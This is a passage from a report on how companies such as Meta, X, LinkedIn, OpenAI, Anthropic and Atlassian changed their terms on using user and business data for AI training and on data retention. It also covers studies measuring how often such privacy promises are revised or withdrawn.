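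Meta also said that publishers could keep using robots.txt, a file that specifies what crawlers may read on a website. Meta has a separate crawler for AI training, which a site can block by name. But the terms did not mention the file or limit what Meta could do with pages collected by its advertising crawler. The News/Media Alliance argued that publishers have to admit that crawler if they want their adverts to work.

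Publishers were much better placed than individual users to challenge Meta's terms quickly, because they had lawyers, trade associations and a competition-law argument. By early November, a Norwegian court had suspended the terms in Norway and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had opened an investigation. Meta has paused the plan but not withdrawn it. As Southern (2026) noted in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, the existing advertising terms still let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, including for training.

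### X's switch and its later terms

X, formerly Twitter, changed its privacy policy to allow AI training well before it let users opt out. In September 2023, it added a sentence saying it might use the information it collected, and publicly available information, to train AI models. Its owner, Elon Musk, said this meant public data, not direct messages.

In late July 2024, users noticed a new setting that allowed X to train Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, on their posts and their conversations with it. X had turned the setting on for everyone, and at first people could turn it off only on the website, not in the phone app. An Irish court later heard that X had started training on Europeans' posts on May 7 but had offered them the setting only from July 16, ten weeks later.

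Since November 15, 2024, X's terms have required people who post to grant it a licence that expressly includes training AI models, "whether generative or another type". The opt-out is in the account settings, not the licence, so X could remove it without changing the contract. A revised privacy policy that took effect the same day also allowed for outside companies to receive users' data and train their own models on it, unless users opt out.

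X's January 15, 2026 terms expanded the definition of users' content to include the prompts they give its AI features and the outputs they receive. X had already been training on Grok conversations under the 2024 setting, so the change seems to cover an existing practice rather than introduce a new use.

Turning the switch off stops future training on a user's posts but cannot remove them from versions of Grok that have already been trained. In the Irish case, X also agreed to stop using European users' public posts that it had processed between May 7 and August 1, 2024. The DPC later opened an inquiry into X as well, according to Digital Rights Monitor.

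### LinkedIn's switch and its extension

LinkedIn, the professional network owned by Microsoft, also introduced a training setting before updating its privacy policy to describe the training. In September 2024, members in the United States found a switch called "Data for Generative AI Improvement" already turned on. LinkedIn revised the policy after journalists asked about it. The company said that opting out would stop it from using a member's data for training from then on, but would not affect past training.

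LinkedIn did not train on EU members' data at that stage. A year later it reversed this, extending training to members in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Canada and Hong Kong from November 3, 2025, according to AI & CloudSummit's *LinkedIn's AI training expansion sparks EU privacy storm* (2025). News of the plan was out by late September, so people who followed it had about five weeks to act.

The extension covered names, photos, job titles, work experience, education, locations and skills, as well as public posts, articles, comments and polls, according to DutchNews.nl (2025). These details are more sensitive together than separately, since a LinkedIn profile ties a real name and face to an employer. LinkedIn excluded private messages. After the DPC raised concerns, LinkedIn also reduced the range of data, left out members under 18, and added filters for sensitive information, according to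 Open Legal Blog Archive's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI training* (2025). The DPC stressed that it had neither approved the training nor found it lawful, according to Gazette.ie's *DPC concerns prompt LinkedIn AI changes*.

Opting out was simpler on LinkedIn than on Facebook, because members only had to flip a switch. It is less clear how far an opt-out covers earlier data. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, advised people in *LinkedIn and your data* (2025) to act before November 3 because the system would not be able to "unlearn" their data afterwards. That warning concerns models LinkedIn has already trained. De Jong described a stricter limit in *LinkedIn's AI Data Training Sparks Privacy Concerns in Europe*, where a late opt-out protects only content the member submits afterwards.

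The difference matters to long-time members. If someone who joined in 2005 opts out in 2026, none of their posts should go into the next model, according to LinkedIn's 2024 explanation. If De Jong is right, LinkedIn could keep using twenty years of their posts in every future model. LinkedIn's statement deserves more weight than De Jong's short news item, but members can't see which rule the company applies.

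### The same product in different regions

| | EU | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, public posts | Training from May 27, 2025; objection form | Training after a pause in 2024; objection form | Already in use by 2024; no objection form |
| Meta, AI chats used for adverts | Left out of the December 2025 change | Left out | Included, with no opt-out |
| X, public posts | Switch; X gave up some posts from 2024 | Switch | Switch |
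| LinkedIn, profiles and public posts | Training from November 3, 2025; switch | Training from November 3, 2025; switch | Training by September 2024; switch |

Meta's row on public posts has the widest gap between regions. An Instagram user in Dublin can refuse training and still keep more than a decade of photos public, while one in Chicago or Sydney has to hide the photos from the public to keep them out of training. The apps are the same and the refusal form already exists, so cost can't be the main obstacle to offering it to everyone. A more likely explanation, from the headline of Fortune's *Meta admits in Australia hearing that it trains AI on user data* (2024), is that Meta trains on the data unless governments force it not to.

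LinkedIn and X give users everywhere much the same opt-out setting. On LinkedIn, Europeans mainly gained time and notice, because their regulators reviewed the plan before training started, whereas Americans found the setting after it had begun. LinkedIn still used Europeans' posts from just as far back and included everyone who did not opt out.

The list of places with extra protection has grown. When Meta started using data from other businesses in its AI's answers, it excluded at launch the regions it had spared in December 2025, plus Brazil, Thailand, South Africa, Turkey, Ecuador, Nigeria and Kenya, Neowin reported. Brazil had ordered Meta to stop training on its citizens' data in 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Your Facebook and Instagram posts are now AI-training data*. Meta has since split the terms for its AI products into separate versions for the UK, Brazil, the European Economic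 Area and the rest of the world, according to Somantix Ledger, a newsletter that tracks changes to terms.

Meta argues that these protections give Europeans later and worse products. Europeans did wait longer for Meta AI. But Meta launched the assistant in the EU in March 2025, two months before it began training on Europeans' posts, so it evidently did not need the posts to launch. Meta has not shown how much the posts have improved the assistant since then.

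People may also find it hard to tell which rules apply to them. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, tested Meta's privacy pages in October 2026 with an American account. The option to object did not appear from the United States. It appeared when Cole used software to simulate a connection from London, but the form then returned an error with the words "only available to people in certain regions". A simulated connection from Belgium gave the same result. Cole suggested that Meta may go by where someone created the account, in which case an American who has moved to Brussels might be unable to use the form.

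## Have promises to business customers held better?

Promises about training have mostly held better for business customers than for individuals. OpenAI stopped training on API customers' data by default in 2023 and still promises not to. Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to business customers, and GitHub left out its business plans when it began training on individuals' Copilot sessions. The main exception is Atlassian, which makes software for managing projects and documents. In August 2026 it started using customers' data in ways that its contract had ruled out the year before.

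Promises about data storage have been less stable. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew zero data retention for its strongest models, but within three months it had to back down.

### OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Until March 1, 2023, OpenAI could train on data that developers sent through its API unless they opted out. It then reversed that default. Under the new policy, which a contributor to OpenAI's developer forum quoted in the thread *Data privacy and GPT3 fine-tuning*, OpenAI would no longer use API data to train or improve its models unless the customer explicitly decided to share it, and would normally delete the data after at most 30 days.

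Neowin's *OpenAI no longer uses API customer data to train its LLMs* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later told CNBC that customers "clearly want us not to train on their data". People using ChatGPT directly might have wanted the same, but their default did not change.

OpenAI's 2023 promise not to train on customer data still stands. OpenAI repeats it, with the original date, in its developer documentation. On its enterprise privacy page, updated in January 2026, OpenAI also applies it to ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu, and to versions for healthcare and teachers. The promise now covers more business products, although OpenAI has expanded its permission to train on data from consumer ChatGPT.

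A business can still share data without its management formally deciding to. OpenAI counts feedback in the Playground, a web page where developers try out models, as one way of opting in, so a developer who rates an answer there may hand over material that the rest of the company has kept out of training.

Anthropic's commercial terms have ruled out training on paying customers' content since they took effect in January 2024. When Anthropic changed the training default for individuals in August 2025, it exempted Claude for Work, its government and education products, and the API. The exemption also covered customers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

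Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API protected paying developers' data more than that of developers using the unpaid service. Google could use what developers sent through the unpaid service to improve its products and develop its machine-learning technology. Human reviewers could read some of it, and Google warned developers not to submit confidential or personal information. Google promised not to use prompts or answers from the paid service to improve its products, although it kept them for a limited time to detect abuse. Developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK got the paid service's data protection even when they used the unpaid service.

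A start-up in Ohio that tests an idea on the free service therefore has much the same default data terms as someone chatting with Gemini at home, but the start-up can opt out only by paying.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an organisation's emails, files and meetings. Since making it generally available to large businesses in November 2023, Microsoft has promised not to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such assistants, on prompts, answers or the documents Copilot retrieves. When Microsoft announced in August 2024 that it would train on consumers' Copilot data, it exempted people signed in with a work account. The promise covers only foundation models, so it does not rule out training smaller models on the same data. Slack and Atlassian have both relied on that kind of distinction.

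### Atlassian's reversal

Atlassian's best-known products are Jira, which teams use to track tasks and software bugs, and Confluence, where they write shared documents. Its AI assistant, Rovo, searches both.

Atlassian used to restrict training on customer data. In AI terms that took effect on October 7, 2025, Atlassian (2025) promised not to use inputs or outputs to "train or improve the AI Offerings across customers". "Input" meant anything a customer provided or made available to an AI feature. Atlassian could still use a customer's data to improve that customer's own service. In late 2025, its chief technology officer, Rajeev Rajan, told Techzine, "Customer data is the customer's data and we are custodians of it." Techzine reported from the interview that Atlassian did not train AI models on customer data, without mentioning the exception for a customer's own service.

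Atlassian dropped the restriction about ten months after those terms took effect. It began giving administrators new "data contribution" settings on April 16, 2026, and planned to finish the rollout by May 19, according to the timeline in its *Data practices built for responsible AI*. A later version of the company's *Data contribution FAQs* confirms that the change took effect on August 17. Customers had about four months' notice, compared with 30 days for GitHub's change.

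There are two kinds of data, and Atlassian treats them differently. "In-app data" is what people write, including Confluence pages and the titles, descriptions and comments on Jira tasks. "Metadata" includes statistics about that content, such as the complexity of a page. The settings depend on the most expensive plan an organisation has, as Atlassian's *Data contribution settings* explains:

| Highest plan | Content people write | Metadata |
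|---|---|---|
| Free or Standard | On, but the customer can turn it off | Always on |
| Premium | Off, but the customer can turn it on | Always on |
| Enterprise | Off, but the customer can turn it on | On, but the customer can turn it off |

Only organisation administrators can change these settings, so an employee who objects has to persuade one of them.

All Atlassian customers can fully opt out of contributing in-app data, as a spokesperson told UC Today (*Atlassian Ties AI Data Collection Controls to Subscription Tier*, 2026), but only Enterprise customers can refuse to contribute metadata.

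Atlassian's definition of "metadata" is broader than UC Today's description of it as signals about how teams work rather than the content they create. It includes "common patterns", which are phrases, keywords and topics taken from search queries and from conversations with Rovo. Atlassian gives "vacation policy" as an example, and mentions training its search models on common search keywords. Questions to Rovo are inputs to an AI feature, so the 2025 contract had ruled out using them this way. Customers on the three cheaper plans now can't opt out of this use.

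Atlassian extracts only phrases that appear often across many customers and leaves out rare ones that might be unique to a single organisation. Using a common phrase like "vacation policy" is unlikely to hurt anyone. Before using contributed data to benefit other customers, Atlassian removes names and email addresses and combines the data with other data.

The content itself is more sensitive. In the data processing addendum that took effect on August 17, Atlassian (2026) defines de-identified data as data that nobody could reasonably link to "an individual data subject" (a person). A company's plan to close a factory, or the code name of an unannounced product, can be secret without identifying anyone. UC Today similarly noted that metadata showing patterns in a company's workflows can be commercially sensitive even without names.

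Under the same addendum, a customer's "configurations and settings" form part of its documented instructions to Atlassian. A small firm that never opens the settings page could therefore appear to have instructed Atlassian to use the firm's documents.

#### Exclusions and changes of plan

Atlassian does not use data from organisations that must comply with HIPAA, the US law on health information, or from certain government and financial customers. According to UC Today, it also excludes customers who manage their own encryption keys and users of its Government Cloud and Isolated Cloud. These arrangements are often specialised or more expensive. Schools and universities have no general exemption, even if a government runs them.

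The change also leaves out products that do not yet have the settings, including Trello, Loom and Bitbucket, where many programmers store code. Atlassian plans to add settings for more products and says it will notify customers when it does.

An organisation can lose its right to refuse data use by moving to a cheaper plan. If an Enterprise customer that has turned off metadata use moves to Premium, Atlassian gives it 30 days to review the settings and then turns metadata use back on. For content, Atlassian keeps the customer's existing choice after a downgrade.

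A customer's existing settings can also apply to new material. When a customer adds another product that the settings cover, Atlassian waits 30 days before using that product's data, but it does not wait when someone creates a new "space", or section, in a product the customer already has. A team that sets up a Confluence space for a confidential merger would need to have content contribution turned off beforehand or exclude the space immediately.

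#### Deletion and retraining

If a customer opts out, Atlassian promises to remove the customer's content within 30 days from the datasets it uses to improve products, and to remove statistics about that content within 90 days. It also promises to retrain any models it has trained on the data, which neither OpenAI nor GitHub promises when a customer opts out.

In *Understand data contribution*, Atlassian sets a 90-day limit for removing the statistics but no deadline for retraining, although UC Today reported that the retraining would be finished within 90 days. Atlassian could keep its promise by waiting for a model's next scheduled update, which might be a month or a year away.

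The same document allows Atlassian to keep data for up to seven years if the company has de-identified and aggregated it enough that it is no longer associated with a particular customer. This data includes the common phrases. Atlassian will stop collecting phrases from a customer who opts out, but it does not promise to withdraw those it already has.

Atlassian's help pages took time to catch up with the new policy. On August 13, 2026, four days before the change took effect, Atlassian updated a page titled "Rovo and Atlassian Intelligence customer data is not used for AI model training". The text below contradicted that title, explaining that Atlassian might use metadata to fine-tune open-source models (train them further for a particular purpose). The next day, the company changed the title to "How Rovo customer data is handled" and kept the text.

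Atlassian still promises never to let outside AI providers train on its customers' data, so the change covers only models that Atlassian runs itself.

### Zoom, Slack and Adobe

Three other companies that sell to businesses changed their wording after customers objected. How much the customers gained varied.

**Zoom** rewrote its terms for video meetings in March 2023 to give itself a broad licence over customers' content, for purposes including machine learning and AI training. The terms attracted little attention until August 6, when the website Stack Diary wrote about them. The next day Zoom added a promise not to train AI on audio, video or chat without the customer's consent. Critics were not satisfied, because the account's manager could consent for everyone in a meeting, and a guest who disagreed could only leave.

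On August 11 Zoom removed the exception for consent and promised not to use audio, video, chats, shared screens, attachments or similar content to train its own or other companies' AI models. Chief executive Eric Yuan blamed a failure in the company's internal process. The new promise was still in Zoom's terms in 2025, but it does not cover technical data about how people use the product.

Slack, the workplace chat service owned by Salesforce, stated on its privacy page that it analysed customers' messages and files to develop AI and machine-learning models. The passage spread on social media in May 2024. Slack included every customer by default, and organisations had to email the company to opt out.

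Slack explained that it used the models for tasks such as ranking search results and suggesting channels and emoji. In response to the anger, it rewrote the page to make clear that it did not use customer data to develop large language models or other generative AI. But it kept the default and the email procedure, and both were still in place in 2025.

**Adobe**, which makes Photoshop, required users in June 2024 to accept updated terms before they could keep using its software. The terms allowed Adobe to access users' content by "automated and manual methods". Designers and photographers feared that Adobe would train image generators on their unpublished work, some of which they had promised clients to keep confidential.

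Adobe replied that it had never trained its Firefly image generator on customers' content. On June 18 it promised in its contract not to train generative AI on customers' files unless the customers submitted them to its stock-image marketplace. That promise was still in force in 2025 but, like Slack's, it covers only generative AI. Adobe can use other kinds of machine learning to analyse files stored on its servers, though customers can opt out.

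Zoom gave up a permission it had written into its own terms, Adobe made a contractual commitment to something it already did, and Slack mainly explained itself more clearly. All three acted within a couple of weeks. In 2026, Meta also paused its commercial terms within weeks, after publishers objected. Individuals have had less success, since GitHub went ahead with training on their sessions despite the complaints posted under its announcement.

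### Why business promises might last longer

Altman's explanation in 2023 was that customers did not want OpenAI to train on their data. A business customer can act on that preference by switching providers, and it may also be able to negotiate its contract or audit the provider. These advantages depend heavily on the customer's size, as the case of Atlassian's smaller customers shows.

Few business customers can negotiate their terms. Atlassian's *Our Approach to Customer Contracts* describes one standard agreement for all its main products and more than 300,000 customers. The company suggests that customers would rather not spend time "going back and forth on legal terms", and it considers its contract generally more favourable to customers than its competitors'. But a standard contract also lets Atlassian change the terms for all those customers at once.

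The 2026 addendum gives every customer audit rights. A customer that signs a confidentiality agreement can ask for a summary of Atlassian's existing audit reports. If that isn't enough, it can put questions to the company once a year. It can inspect Atlassian's premises only if these steps leave it unable to check compliance, normally with 60 days' notice and at its own expense. A bank might do this, but a design studio with eight employees almost certainly won't. An audit would also show only whether Atlassian had followed the new terms, without giving the customer a right to refuse them.

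Leaving is the most realistic option, but the contract makes it easier for some customers than for others. In its customer agreement dated October 1, 2026, Atlassian (2026) promises reasonable efforts to post changes 30 days ahead. For paying customers, changes normally take effect at the next order or renewal. Atlassian can apply them sooner if the law requires it or if they reflect new product features. In that case, a customer who objects has 30 days to cancel and get a refund for the unused period. A new data setting could arguably fall under the exception for new features.

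Atlassian can change the terms for customers on free plans at any time, without waiting for a renewal date, and it caps its total liability to them at $100. A paying customer can normally claim up to the amount it paid over the previous 12 months.

A refund also doesn't cover the work of switching to another product. A company that has recorded every software bug in Jira since 2015 can export the records, but it still has to find another system, rebuild its procedures and retrain its staff. A developer who uses a model through an API can often switch to a competitor's model by changing a modest amount of code. This may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have been more careful with API customers than Atlassian has been with small firms.

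OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can also train on conversations from millions of individuals, which makes it easier for them to promise not to train on business customers' data. GitHub is in the same position. Atlassian sells mostly to organisations, so if it wants real examples of people at work, it has to get them from those customers, and it took the most data from the ones who paid least. If this explanation is right, promises to businesses are most at risk at companies without a large consumer service.

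"Business customer" is too broad a category to predict how well a promise will hold. An eight-person studio paying for Atlassian's Standard plan has weaker protection for its metadata than a free ChatGPT user has for chats, because only the ChatGPT user can opt out of training.

### Zero data retention

A provider that promises not to train on a business's data can still keep a copy of it. In ordinary API use, OpenAI may store prompts and answers in logs it uses to detect abuse. Stored data can leak, and a court can order a company to hand it over, so a hospital or law firm may need zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no such copy. In 2025, when a US court made OpenAI preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, API customers with zero data retention were unaffected.

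Not keeping prompts also protects customers against later changes in terms. A provider that rewrites its contract in 2027 can't train on a customer's prompts from 2026 if it never kept them.

Providers generally offer zero data retention only to businesses they have approved, and it does not suit every product. OpenAI notes that some API features need to store data to work, for example to continue a task over several requests.

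The arrangement also makes misuse harder to detect. Someone planning a cyberattack can divide the work into dozens of requests that each look harmless. A provider that deletes every request may never see the pattern.

Anthropic prioritised addressing this kind of misuse in June 2026. When it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, it required businesses using them to let it keep their prompts and answers for at least 30 days, even if they used the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. This also affected other models, because Anthropic made zero data retention unavailable in any workspace or organisation where people could access the two new ones. Customers could keep zero data retention by staying on older models.

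Anthropic did not start training on business customers' data, so its main promise to them held. But a customer that had chosen Claude partly for zero data retention now had to give up that protection or do without the best models. Anthropic had reserved the right to require this in its Covered Models clause.

OpenAI, by contrast, announced on August 19 that it was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers. The system looks for signs of misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined warning, while the customer keeps zero data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI has published few technical details, so customers can't yet judge how much a warning reveals.

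Anthropic changed its position about two weeks later, when it launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that businesses had complained that the rule made it hard to use the company's most capable models with sensitive information. Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, planned for that autumn. In the meantime, eligible enterprise customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data.

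The reversal restored the old arrangement only for businesses that qualify for the exception. Anthropic still lists Fable 5.1 among the models with a default minimum of 30 days, so other businesses remain under the June rule.

The replacement isn't quite zero data retention either. The system stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Anthropic describes the privacy as equivalent, which may well be true for keeping the data from Anthropic, but there is now a stored copy that didn't exist before. A law firm that has promised its clients to keep no record of their prompts would have to store one itself, protect it from theft and perhaps produce it in court.

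## How often do the terms change, and in which direction?

Leading AI companies revise their privacy policies several times a year, and the revisions often have nothing to do with training. It is much rarer for a company to withdraw a promise not to train. Of the seven such promises whose dates are roughly known, companies have withdrawn two. That is about one withdrawal for every seven to nine years, counting the combined time that all seven promises stood.

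### Counting the edits

For *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supporting documents, such as help articles and data processing agreements, from 11 companies in five countries. The documents run up to August 2025. The researchers excluded Google's and Meta's general privacy policies because these cover many other products, so the 74 versions come from the other nine companies.

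They took old versions from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and used a program to compare each version with the next, sentence by sentence. The program ignored identical sentences and paired each remaining old sentence with the most similar new one. If the pair scored above 0.5 for similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, the program recorded a modification. Otherwise it recorded a deletion. It counted any leftover new sentences as additions.

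This produced 3,463 edits, most of them additions. Two of the researchers then sorted the edits by subject and agreed on 92.8% of them before discussing the rest.

Judging by the dates, Anthropic revised its policy about every ten weeks between February 2023 and May 2025. Mistral, a French developer, revised its policy about every eight weeks, and Cohere, a Canadian one, about every ten months. OpenAI had 22 versions from February 2021 to June 2025, though that count seems to include its separate European policy. The archive can miss versions that a company replaced quickly, so the true intervals may be shorter.

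Most edits concerned what data companies collect and how they use it. Sections for particular groups, such as Californians or children, also changed often. Tao and colleagues chart the share of edits about model training but do not give the number in their text. Even an exact share would be hard to interpret because the categories overlap. For example, OpenAI widened what it could train on when it expanded its definition of "Content", but a researcher could reasonably classify that edit as one about data collection.

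A large number of edits doesn't show that protection got weaker. Tao and colleagues labelled edits by subject, not by whether they helped users, and their examples go in several directions:

- **Stronger:** OpenAI added the word "only" to a sentence about when its contractors may store personal information.
- **Weaker:** In May 2025 Mistral deleted a promise to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to remove identifying details before training. xAI had once treated everyone under 18 as a child but lowered the age to 13.
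- **Neutral:** Several companies replaced "personal information" with "personal data", the term in European law.
- **Back and forth:** OpenAI removed "may" from "we may aggregate" in its European policy, which made the sentence a firm statement, and later put the word back.

The program gave the word "only" in OpenAI's terms the same weight as a change of terminology, although "only" limits what a contractor can do. It would also count moving a list of definitions to another document as a series of deletions, even if every definition still applied.

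The policies also became slightly less vague. The share of sentences containing a word such as "might" or "sometimes" fell from 81% in 2023 to 75% in 2025. But the policies became a little harder to read, and companies moved more of the detail into separate documents.

### What prompts a change

Tao and colleagues compared the revision dates with those of 18 product launches and regulatory actions. Revisions often coincided with launches. Until December 2023, for example, Mistral's policy said that it "does not collect private or customer data". That month, the company released a product and had to describe the data it was now collecting.

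Revisions that followed regulators' actions usually took longer. A month after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI added explanations of its legal grounds and a notice about training. xAI added a section for Europeans nearly three months after Ireland's privacy regulator took X to court in August 2024. A US executive order on AI in 2023 had no visible effect on American companies' policies, perhaps because it was aimed mostly at federal agencies.

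The researchers describe these matches as correlations. Dates alone are weak evidence, because a company that revises its policy every ten weeks will usually have a revision within five weeks of any event, related or not. The content of the edits is more convincing. Italy had objected to a lack of transparency about data use, and OpenAI responded with text on that subject.

The study's timeline included only launches and regulators, so it could not have detected a third cause, customers' complaints. These came shortly before Zoom and Adobe strengthened their terms, and before Anthropic partly restored zero data retention. Companies also change terms because they want the data, as Anthropic and GitHub said when they began training on individuals' sessions by default.

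### Comparing companies at one moment

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared companies with each other instead of tracking changes over time. They read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They coded the documents by hand, and a second team member checked each person's work.

The paper's abstract states that all six companies "appear to" train on users' chats by default, but its table lists Amazon as "Not Specified". Amazon's privacy policies did not mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot, Nova. The notice told users that Amazon might review and keep their interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". That is good evidence that Amazon allows itself to train on chats.

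Anthropic's place among the six also depends on timing. In May 2025 it still required people to opt in to training, and King and colleagues updated their findings when it announced its change in August. Based on the May documents alone, only four companies' policies allowed training by default.

The paper is also inconsistent about Google. Its text groups Google with Meta as offering no clear way to opt out, but its table lists one for Google. Google's setting also controls saved history, so researchers could reasonably disagree about whether it is a clear way to opt out of training.

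*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison six months later, using the terms that applied to EU consumers on November 6, 2025, for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek. Five of the six contracts allowed training unless the user opted out, even for paying users. Gemini was the exception, but only because the comparison was limited to contract documents and Google describes training in a separate privacy notice.

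That method can make a company look worse for putting a rule in its contract. Pandit and colleagues marked only Claude as using some data after an opt-out, because Anthropic's terms say it trains on conversations people rate. OpenAI now has the same rule, but states it on a help page that their method would exclude.

They also found that all six contracts promised 30 days' notice of new terms. The Anthropic consumer contract described earlier sets no fixed notice period, so Europeans may have a better guarantee than people elsewhere.

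Reading these documents is difficult even for specialists. Two people answered 59 questions about each service, for 354 answers in all. In 86 cases, they gave different answers or one found information the other had not recorded. They disagreed most about Copilot and DeepSeek, and least about Le Chat, whose terms fit on a single page.

The large assistants are not typical of the whole market. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) examined romantic chatbot services and found only three that let users refuse training, one of which required them to contact the company. People may tell such a chatbot things they would not tell a general assistant, so the lack of an opt-out could matter more.

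### Archives that track terms

Measuring how the terms change requires old copies of the documents. Some companies provide them, such as OpenAI, which links to the previous version at the top of its US privacy policy. Help pages often don't link to earlier versions.

Independent archives fill part of the gap. Volunteers maintain Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* collection, which has followed AI services since September 2023 and covers 141 documents from 48 services. The University of Bremen in Germany uses a newer Open Terms Archive collection, which has checked 56 documents from 12 services twice a day since November 2025. Both collections started after ChatGPT's first months, so researchers still depend on the Wayback Machine for the earliest changes.

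Commercial trackers are faster but less reliable. ConductAtlas (2026) counted 36 changes to OpenAI's documents by June 12, 2026, compared with 19 for Gemini and 3 for Anthropic. At least two of OpenAI's changes affected only formatting, including one to the spacing around links. ConductAtlas follows 15 OpenAI documents, so the total partly reflects how many documents a company publishes.

In the same analysis, ConductAtlas reported that in June OpenAI deleted its description of advertising controls and added language about scanning people's contacts. But OpenAI's US policy of May 18 already covered contacts, and ConductAtlas' own timeline dates that language to March. The June entry also mentions a new addendum for Korea, so the program may have compared the US policy with a version for another region and reported the differences as changes. ConductAtlas labels the May 18 summary in its *Change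 record* (2026) as written by a model and "not read by a person", so its findings are best treated as leads to check against the original documents.

### How long promises not to train have lasted

The promises described in earlier sections allow a rough estimate of how long a particular promise is likely to last, which edits and snapshots don't show. The table includes promises not to train on people's data, or not to do so unless they agree, with the years counted up to December 5, 2026.

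| Promise not to train | Made | How it began | Status | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API customers | March 1, 2023 | Stronger: ended training by default | Stands | 3.8 |
| Anthropic, individuals | July 2023 at the earliest | At Claude's public launch or later | Ended August 28, 2025 | 2.1 at most |
| Zoom, meeting content | August 11, 2023 | Stronger: removed a permission to train | In force in 2025 | At least 1.4 |
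| Microsoft 365 Copilot, foundation models | November 2023 | At general release | Stands | 3.1 |
| Anthropic, business customers | January 2024 | In new commercial terms | Stands | 2.9 |
| Adobe, generative AI | June 18, 2024 | Stronger: put existing practice in the contract | In force in 2025 | At least 0.5 |
| Atlassian, training across customers | October 7, 2025, or earlier | In its AI terms | Ended August 17, 2026 | 0.9 |

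The promises stood for a total of about 14.7 years, and companies withdrew two of them:

2 ÷ 14.7 = 0.14 withdrawals per year, or about one every seven years.

If Zoom's and Adobe's promises still stand today, the total rises to 18.6 years and the rate falls to about one every nine years.

The calculation has to include promises that are still in force. The two withdrawn promises lasted a year and a half on average, while OpenAI's promise to API customers has already lasted more than twice that long. Someone who counted only the withdrawn promises might expect any such promise to fail within two years.

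Two withdrawals are too few to estimate a rate precisely, however. If withdrawals happen at random and at a constant rate, two in 14.7 years is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every two years to one every 60 years (95% range). The table cannot support a forecast for any one company, or a precise comparison between individuals and businesses. Only one of the seven promises was made specifically to individual users of an AI assistant, and Anthropic withdrew it.

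The rate also makes companies that never made a promise look stable, even if their terms give people little protection. OpenAI, for example, has trained on individuals' ChatGPT conversations by default since the service launched, so it had no promise to withdraw.

The rate is somewhat higher if promises about advertising are counted. OpenAI made one in June 2023 and reversed it in April 2026. In January 2026 it promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, and that promise still stands. Including both gives three withdrawals in 18.5 years, or about one every six years. Anthropic's withdrawal of zero data retention in June 2026 would raise the rate further, but it can't be included without a starting date for that promise.

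News coverage could bias the estimate upwards, because journalists report reversals and rarely write about a company that kept its terms the same. Quiet withdrawals could bias it downwards. In May 2025, Mistral deleted one sentence from a long policy, and Tao and colleagues found the change by comparing archived text. Help pages that nobody archived may have had many more such deletions. A company could also start training on data without changing any document, which would not show up in the table or the studies.

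### How companies handled the changes

Companies differed in how much warning they gave and what they did with older data. The table compares eight changes that increased what a company could collect, store or train on.

| Change | Notice | Default afterwards | Older data | Earlier refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo, processing speech on the device, March 2025 | Under a month | Audio goes to Amazon | Amazon had no earlier audio from these users | Overridden |
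| Meta, Europeans' public posts, May 2025 | At least four weeks | Training on | Included | Kept |
| Gemini, uploaded files, September 2025 | 20 days | Training on a sample if activity setting was on | Excluded | Kept |
| Claude, individuals, August to October 2025 | About six weeks | Training on, with a required choice | Only chats that people reopen | None needed before; everyone chose afresh |
| LinkedIn, Europe and elsewhere, November 2025 | About five weeks | Training on | Included | New switch |
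| GitHub Copilot, individuals, April 2026 | 30 days | Training on | Unclear | Kept |
| Claude, zero data retention, June 2026 | None before the new models' release | At least 30 days' storage, but no training | Nothing stored to use | Kept only on older models |
| Atlassian, August 2026 | About four months | Depends on plan | Unclear | New settings |

Providers usually gave three to six weeks' notice of the six changes that concerned training. Atlassian gave much more, but it also removed some customers' ability to opt out. OpenAI emailed users about its April 2026 marketing change, which did not involve training, on the day of the change.

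Meta and LinkedIn applied their changes to old posts, whereas Google and Anthropic mostly limited theirs to new material. One reason may be that a social network's archive is valuable because it covers many years, while an assistant with millions of users collects new conversations quickly.

Users' explicit refusals have lasted better than defaults that kept their data out of training. Meta, Google and GitHub kept the choices of people who had refused, as did OpenAI when it separated training from chat history in 2024. Amazon is the clearest exception. Anthropic and Atlassian had no earlier refusals to carry over, because Claude users and Atlassian customers had relied on the default.

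## What does an opt-out cover, and can anyone check that it is honoured?

Even if an opt-out survives every change of terms, it applies only when the provider chooses which conversations to copy into its training data. It doesn't remove copies the provider has already made, and the terms allow some copying despite an opt-out. Users can see the opt-out setting but not the data it controls.

### From the screen to a released model

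Providers disclose only parts of this process. The steps below fill the gaps with the usual way of training a language model.

1. Someone types a question or uploads a file. The app sends it to the provider's servers, often with earlier messages or saved memories, and the model answers.
2. The provider stores the conversation. The training switch doesn't control this. In 2025, for example, a US court order made OpenAI keep even deleted chats, an obligation that ended on September 26 of that year, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).
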